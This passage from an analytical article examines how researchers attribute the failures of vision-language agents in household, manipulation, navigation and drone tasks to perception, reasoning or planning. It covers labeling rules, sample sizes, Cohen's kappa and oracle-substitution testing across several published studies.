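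The 33% figure for manipulation comes from an agent that already had help with perception. Its images had boxes drawn around the objects, and it received the objects' positions as text. Without the boxes, GPT-4o's success on the basic manipulation tasks fell from 39.6% to 27.1%, so perception would probably have caused a larger share of failures without them.

Multiple-choice questions give a model little chance to make planning errors, because a model answering a single question can't forget a step halfway through a task. In two of the four datasets used for the web and phone questions, the model only has to choose where to click, and a wrong option can be just a few pixels from the right one. Such questions make a high share of locating errors almost inevitable.

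Gupta and colleagues also compared how 12 models ranked on the spatial planning questions and on an interactive benchmark. The rankings were very similar, with a correlation of 0.895, where 1 would mean an identical order. This supports using the questions to compare models, but it doesn't show that the models failed for the same reasons in both tests.

Perception's share of failures also depends on how well the rest of the agent works. Suppose an agent fails 44 of 100 tasks, 4 because of perception and 40 because of planning. Perception then accounts for 9% of the failures. With a perfect planner, the agent would fail only those 4 tasks, and perception's share would rise to 100%.

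*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* describes a system close to this extreme. A vision-language model explores a simulated home and records where things are. A planner then searches for a sequence of actions, and formal rules exclude any action that would be impossible in the recorded scene. The system succeeded in over 90% of tasks in two environments, and most of its remaining failures came from errors in recording the scene. In one environment it completed over 95% of tasks, but under a third when the planner had only the search or only the rules, so most failures of these weaker versions were planning failures.

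Multiplying perception's share of failures by the overall failure rate makes the comparison fairer. GPT-4o failed 43.7% of the household tasks and 71.1% of the manipulation tasks, so perception errors caused about 2% of all household episodes (0.04 × 43.7) and about 23% of all manipulation episodes (0.33 × 71.1) to fail. These figures are approximate because Yang and colleagues took ten failures from each category of task, however many failures the category had.

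### Whether a misjudged distance is a perception error

Yang and colleagues have three labels that could fit a gripper closing three centimetres short of a cup. Misjudging an object's position or depth is a perception error, failing to reason about spatial relationships is a reasoning error, and specifying an inaccurate movement is a planning error. The gripper's movement alone doesn't show which label applies.

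The same problem affects the main conclusion of *HumanCLAW*, that perception is not the bottleneck. In 3,706 episodes across the nine models, the agent found the object but failed to reach it and stop within 20 centimetres. Siyao and colleagues sorted these episodes as follows.

| What happened | Share |
|---|---|
| Stopped too far away | 30% |
| Arrived but kept moving | 20% |
| Lost sight of the object or found it too late | 17% |
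| Walked against an obstacle without noticing | 14% |
| Moved freely but never closed in | 10% |
| Claimed to see the object when it was out of view | 9% |

They count only the last row as perception failures. They attribute stopping too far away, failing to detect arrival and walking against an obstacle to a lack of "embodied self-awareness", meaning the model loses track of where its body is. But by the definition used here, an agent that treats a sofa a metre away as already reached has made a perception error, because its estimate of the scene is wrong in a way that matters to the task. Adding the agents that stopped too far away raises the perception share from 9% to 39%, and adding all three groups raises it to 73%.

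These higher figures may be too high. The models had to estimate distances to visible objects at every step, but the rule for identifying stops that were too far away uses only the agent's final position, not the model's distance estimate. An agent that stopped half a metre away may have judged the distance correctly and considered it close enough, although its instructions asked for "zero distance". When Siyao and colleagues relaxed the limit from 20 centimetres to one metre, the success rate of the best model, Gemini 3.1, rose from 42.4% to 52.5% of all episodes.

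The models also received no data on touch or limb position. If a leg catches on a table below the camera's view, the collision may barely show in the image. As with occlusion, better image recognition would not help much.

Another experiment suggests that some spatial errors begin after the image has reached the model. Before certain movements, the software used a short separate prompt to check the decision against the current view, for example by asking whether the agent had arrived. When the researchers removed this check from an agent based on Gemma-4-31B, its success in reaching the object fell from 27% to 2% over 100 episodes, while its success in finding the object fell only from 58% to 51%. The current image therefore often held enough information to judge arrival, but the model did not use it well when given the main prompt, which included a long record of earlier steps.

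Extra reasoning can also help models with tasks that look purely visual. In the tests by Gupta and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 16.0% of the web and phone questions correctly without extended reasoning and 47.0% with it. When a model fails to locate a button, it may therefore be making a perception error that better reasoning would correct.

### Which error gets the blame

Many failed episodes contain several errors, so the share of failure attributed to perception depends on which errors the researchers count.

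| Number of failures | First error | Later error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Doesn't recognise the cup | Searches the same room twice |
| 3 | Misjudges the distance to the cup | Doesn't try again after missing |
| 2 | Tries to reach into a closed cupboard | Mistakes a bowl for the cup |
| 3 | Tries to reach into a closed cupboard | None |

One rule counts only the earliest error in an episode as the cause of failure. Another labels an episode with every error it contains, so the percentages can add up to more than 100. The table shows the share of failures attributed to perception under each rule, with the misjudged distances counted either as reasoning errors or as perception errors.

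| Rule | Distance counts as reasoning | Distance counts as perception |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest error only | 20% | 50% |
| Every error | 40% | 70% |

The robot did the same things in all four calculations, so none of the percentages shows how many cups it would have delivered with perfect perception. Even if it had recognised the bowl correctly, it would still have had to open the cupboard.

Yang and colleagues seem to have counted errors instead of episodes. They reported a perception share of 33%, but one label for each of their 50 manipulation failures would have produced only even percentages. Gupta and colleagues asked for the single most fitting cause for each failure.

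Siyao and colleagues assigned each failure a cause using the first matching rule in a fixed list, which may not identify the earliest error. For failures to find the object, the first rule applies if the object came into view and the model didn't mention it. If an agent overlooks a sofa and later gets stuck behind a table, the program attributes the failure to perception even if getting stuck did more harm. The rule also counts an object as visible if it covers 100 pixels, about 10 by 10 in a 512 by 512 image, which may be too small to recognise. Both choices tend to increase the 23% attributed to perception.

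That 23% also hides large differences between models, which can be calculated from the published success rates. Gemini 3.1 brought the object into view in 69.9% of all episodes and also mentioned it in 64.9%. Perception therefore caused 5.0 percentage points of its 35.1% failure rate, or 14% of its failures to find the object. For Claude 4.8, the two rates were 55.7% and 32.6%, so perception caused 34% of its failures. Siyao and colleagues' description of recognition as largely solved fits the strongest models in their test, but Claude 4.8 never mentioned the object in about two-fifths of the episodes in which it was visible.

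### How reliable the labels are

Small samples make some of the percentages uncertain even if every label is correct. If each failure had one label, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 22% to 47% for the 33% that Yang and colleagues found in manipulation, and roughly 1% to 12% for the 4% in household planning. The difference between the two tasks is probably real. The error analysis also does not show how often two people would choose the same label.

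Gupta and colleagues had Gemini label its own mistakes, using the question, the correct answer and its earlier reasoning. A model that misread an image once may misread it again when it explains the error. The researchers reviewed 100 of the labels by hand and report that they were accurate, but give no rate of agreement. If the review covered the five areas equally, it checked about 20 labels in each. Even if 18 of those 20 were correct, the true accuracy in that area could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. Reviewers who see an existing label may also accept one they would not have chosen themselves.

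A high rate of agreement can be misleading when one label is very common. Suppose two labellers each assign "locating the wrong element" to 78% of errors and "other" to the rest. If they chose at random, they would still agree in 0.78² + 0.22², or about 66%, of cases. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

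If the labellers agreed in 85% of cases, kappa would be (0.85 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66), or about 0.56, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Siyao and colleagues label failures with a program that always gives the same log the same label, so anyone with the logs can reproduce the count. But the labels can still be wrong about the cause. Among failures to find the object, the largest category is ineffective exploration, which contains every case that matched none of the earlier rules. Some of those agents may have searched badly, while others may have mistaken a doorway for a wall and never tried to go through it.

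### Correcting one output and running the agent again

Chen and colleagues avoided much of this guesswork with CanTest, the form of oracle substitution described earlier for navigation agents. CanTest separates four capabilities, including "decision", which means choosing the next move. The researchers attributed each failure to one capability, then tested whether correcting that capability fixed the failure. The table shows the range of results for three agents.

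| Capability | Source of the corrected output | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Labels and boxes from a separate image-recognition model | 83.5% to 85.8% |
| Memory | A record of those labels along the route | 81.3% to 83.6% |
| Planning | An efficient route calculated from the full map | 86.4% to 89.7% |
| Decision | The next move in the agent's own plan | 94.9% to 96.7% |

The outcome changed when the researchers changed one output, which is better evidence of cause than a label. However, CanTest attributes a failure to a capability only if correcting that capability's output has already led to success. High repair rates are therefore partly built into the method, and they are weaker evidence than they seem that the corrected outputs were accurate.

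A successful correction also doesn't prove that the corrected part was at fault. Suppose an agent overlooks the green door named in its instructions and plans a route past it. Giving it the correct label for the door might lead to success, but so might a planning oracle that gives it the route from the full map. The planner may have done as well as it could with the information it had, and the oracle would have helped by supplying knowledge that no planner could have worked out from the camera images.

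CanTest's perception oracle has the opposite weakness, because it relies on another image-recognition model instead of the simulator's list of objects. If the two models disagree, the agent may be right. The rule also assigns no cause to a failure if preventing it would require two corrections at once.

Perception accounted for 26% to 31% of the attributed failures, depending on the agent. These figures don't estimate how often perception would fail in ordinary use, because CanTest generates instructions designed to make the agent fail. It also steers the search towards capabilities that have produced few failures so far, which helps developers find many kinds of fault but makes each capability's share of the failures more equal.

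### Right action, wrong name

Most of these studies infer what a model perceived from what it wrote. Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how closely a model's words match its actions in *VLAN*. They reconstructed real places from video and added obstacles such as barriers, cones and overhanging branches. Seven small models then planned movements for a drone or a four-legged robot, using a few images, the first two movements and the target's location. A plan succeeded if it reached the target without a collision. The researchers separately checked whether the model's written output named the correct type of obstacle.

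Idefics3-8B named the obstacle incorrectly but still succeeded in 40.4% of all cases, and both named it correctly and succeeded in 14.9%. It named most obstacles incorrectly, so these figures alone don't show whether a correct name helped. The table, calculated from the published results, compares the success rates for correct and incorrect names.

| Model | Obstacles named correctly | Success with correct name | Success with wrong name |
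|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 45.3% | 64% | 61% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 38.8% | 68% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.1% | 57% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 28.1% | 17% | 12% |
| Idefics3-8B | 25.3% | 59% | 54% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 21.2% | 21% | 26% |
| Molmo2-8B | 14.5% | 33% | 28% |

When the models named the obstacle correctly, their plans succeeded at most seven percentage points more often, and Llama's succeeded slightly less often. For these models, correctly naming the obstacle is therefore a poor predictor of whether the plan will succeed.

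One reason is that a model can avoid an obstacle without identifying it correctly. A model that mislabels a cone as a post can still steer around it, because avoidance depends on the obstacle's position and size. In other cases the obstacle may not be in the way. A drone can fly over a low barrier, and since the model has the target's location, a straight path may succeed even if the model never detected the barrier.

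The network may also use different information for its words and its movements. Both depend on the same image, but the model doesn't necessarily use the written name to choose the movement. It may detect that something blocks the left side of the path, move right to avoid it, and then give the obstacle a plausible but wrong name.

The opposite mismatch is also ambiguous. In 23.3% of cases, Qwen2.5-VL-3B named the obstacle correctly but still failed. Hu and colleagues call this "pure planning failure" in one place but caution elsewhere that the model may have misjudged the obstacle's position. The model's plans avoided collisions at least 94% of the time but reached the target in only 13% of drone cases and 5% of robot cases. Hu and colleagues describe it as safe but inactive, so poor planning is the more likely explanation for many of its failures.

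The same uncertainty affects the other counts. Siyao and colleagues treat an object as unseen if the model never mentions it, but a model could detect a sofa without mentioning it. Yang and colleagues look for perception errors in GPT-4o's written description, but the model could write "red cup" and then reach for the wrong object because it got the cup's position wrong.

Researchers could test whether the model plans from its description or from the image by changing each separately. They could replace "post" with "cone" in the description, leave the image alone and see whether the planned path changes, then move the cone in the image and keep the description the same. If the path changed only when the cone moved, the model was using the image and not the name, and counting wrong names would do little to explain why it fails.
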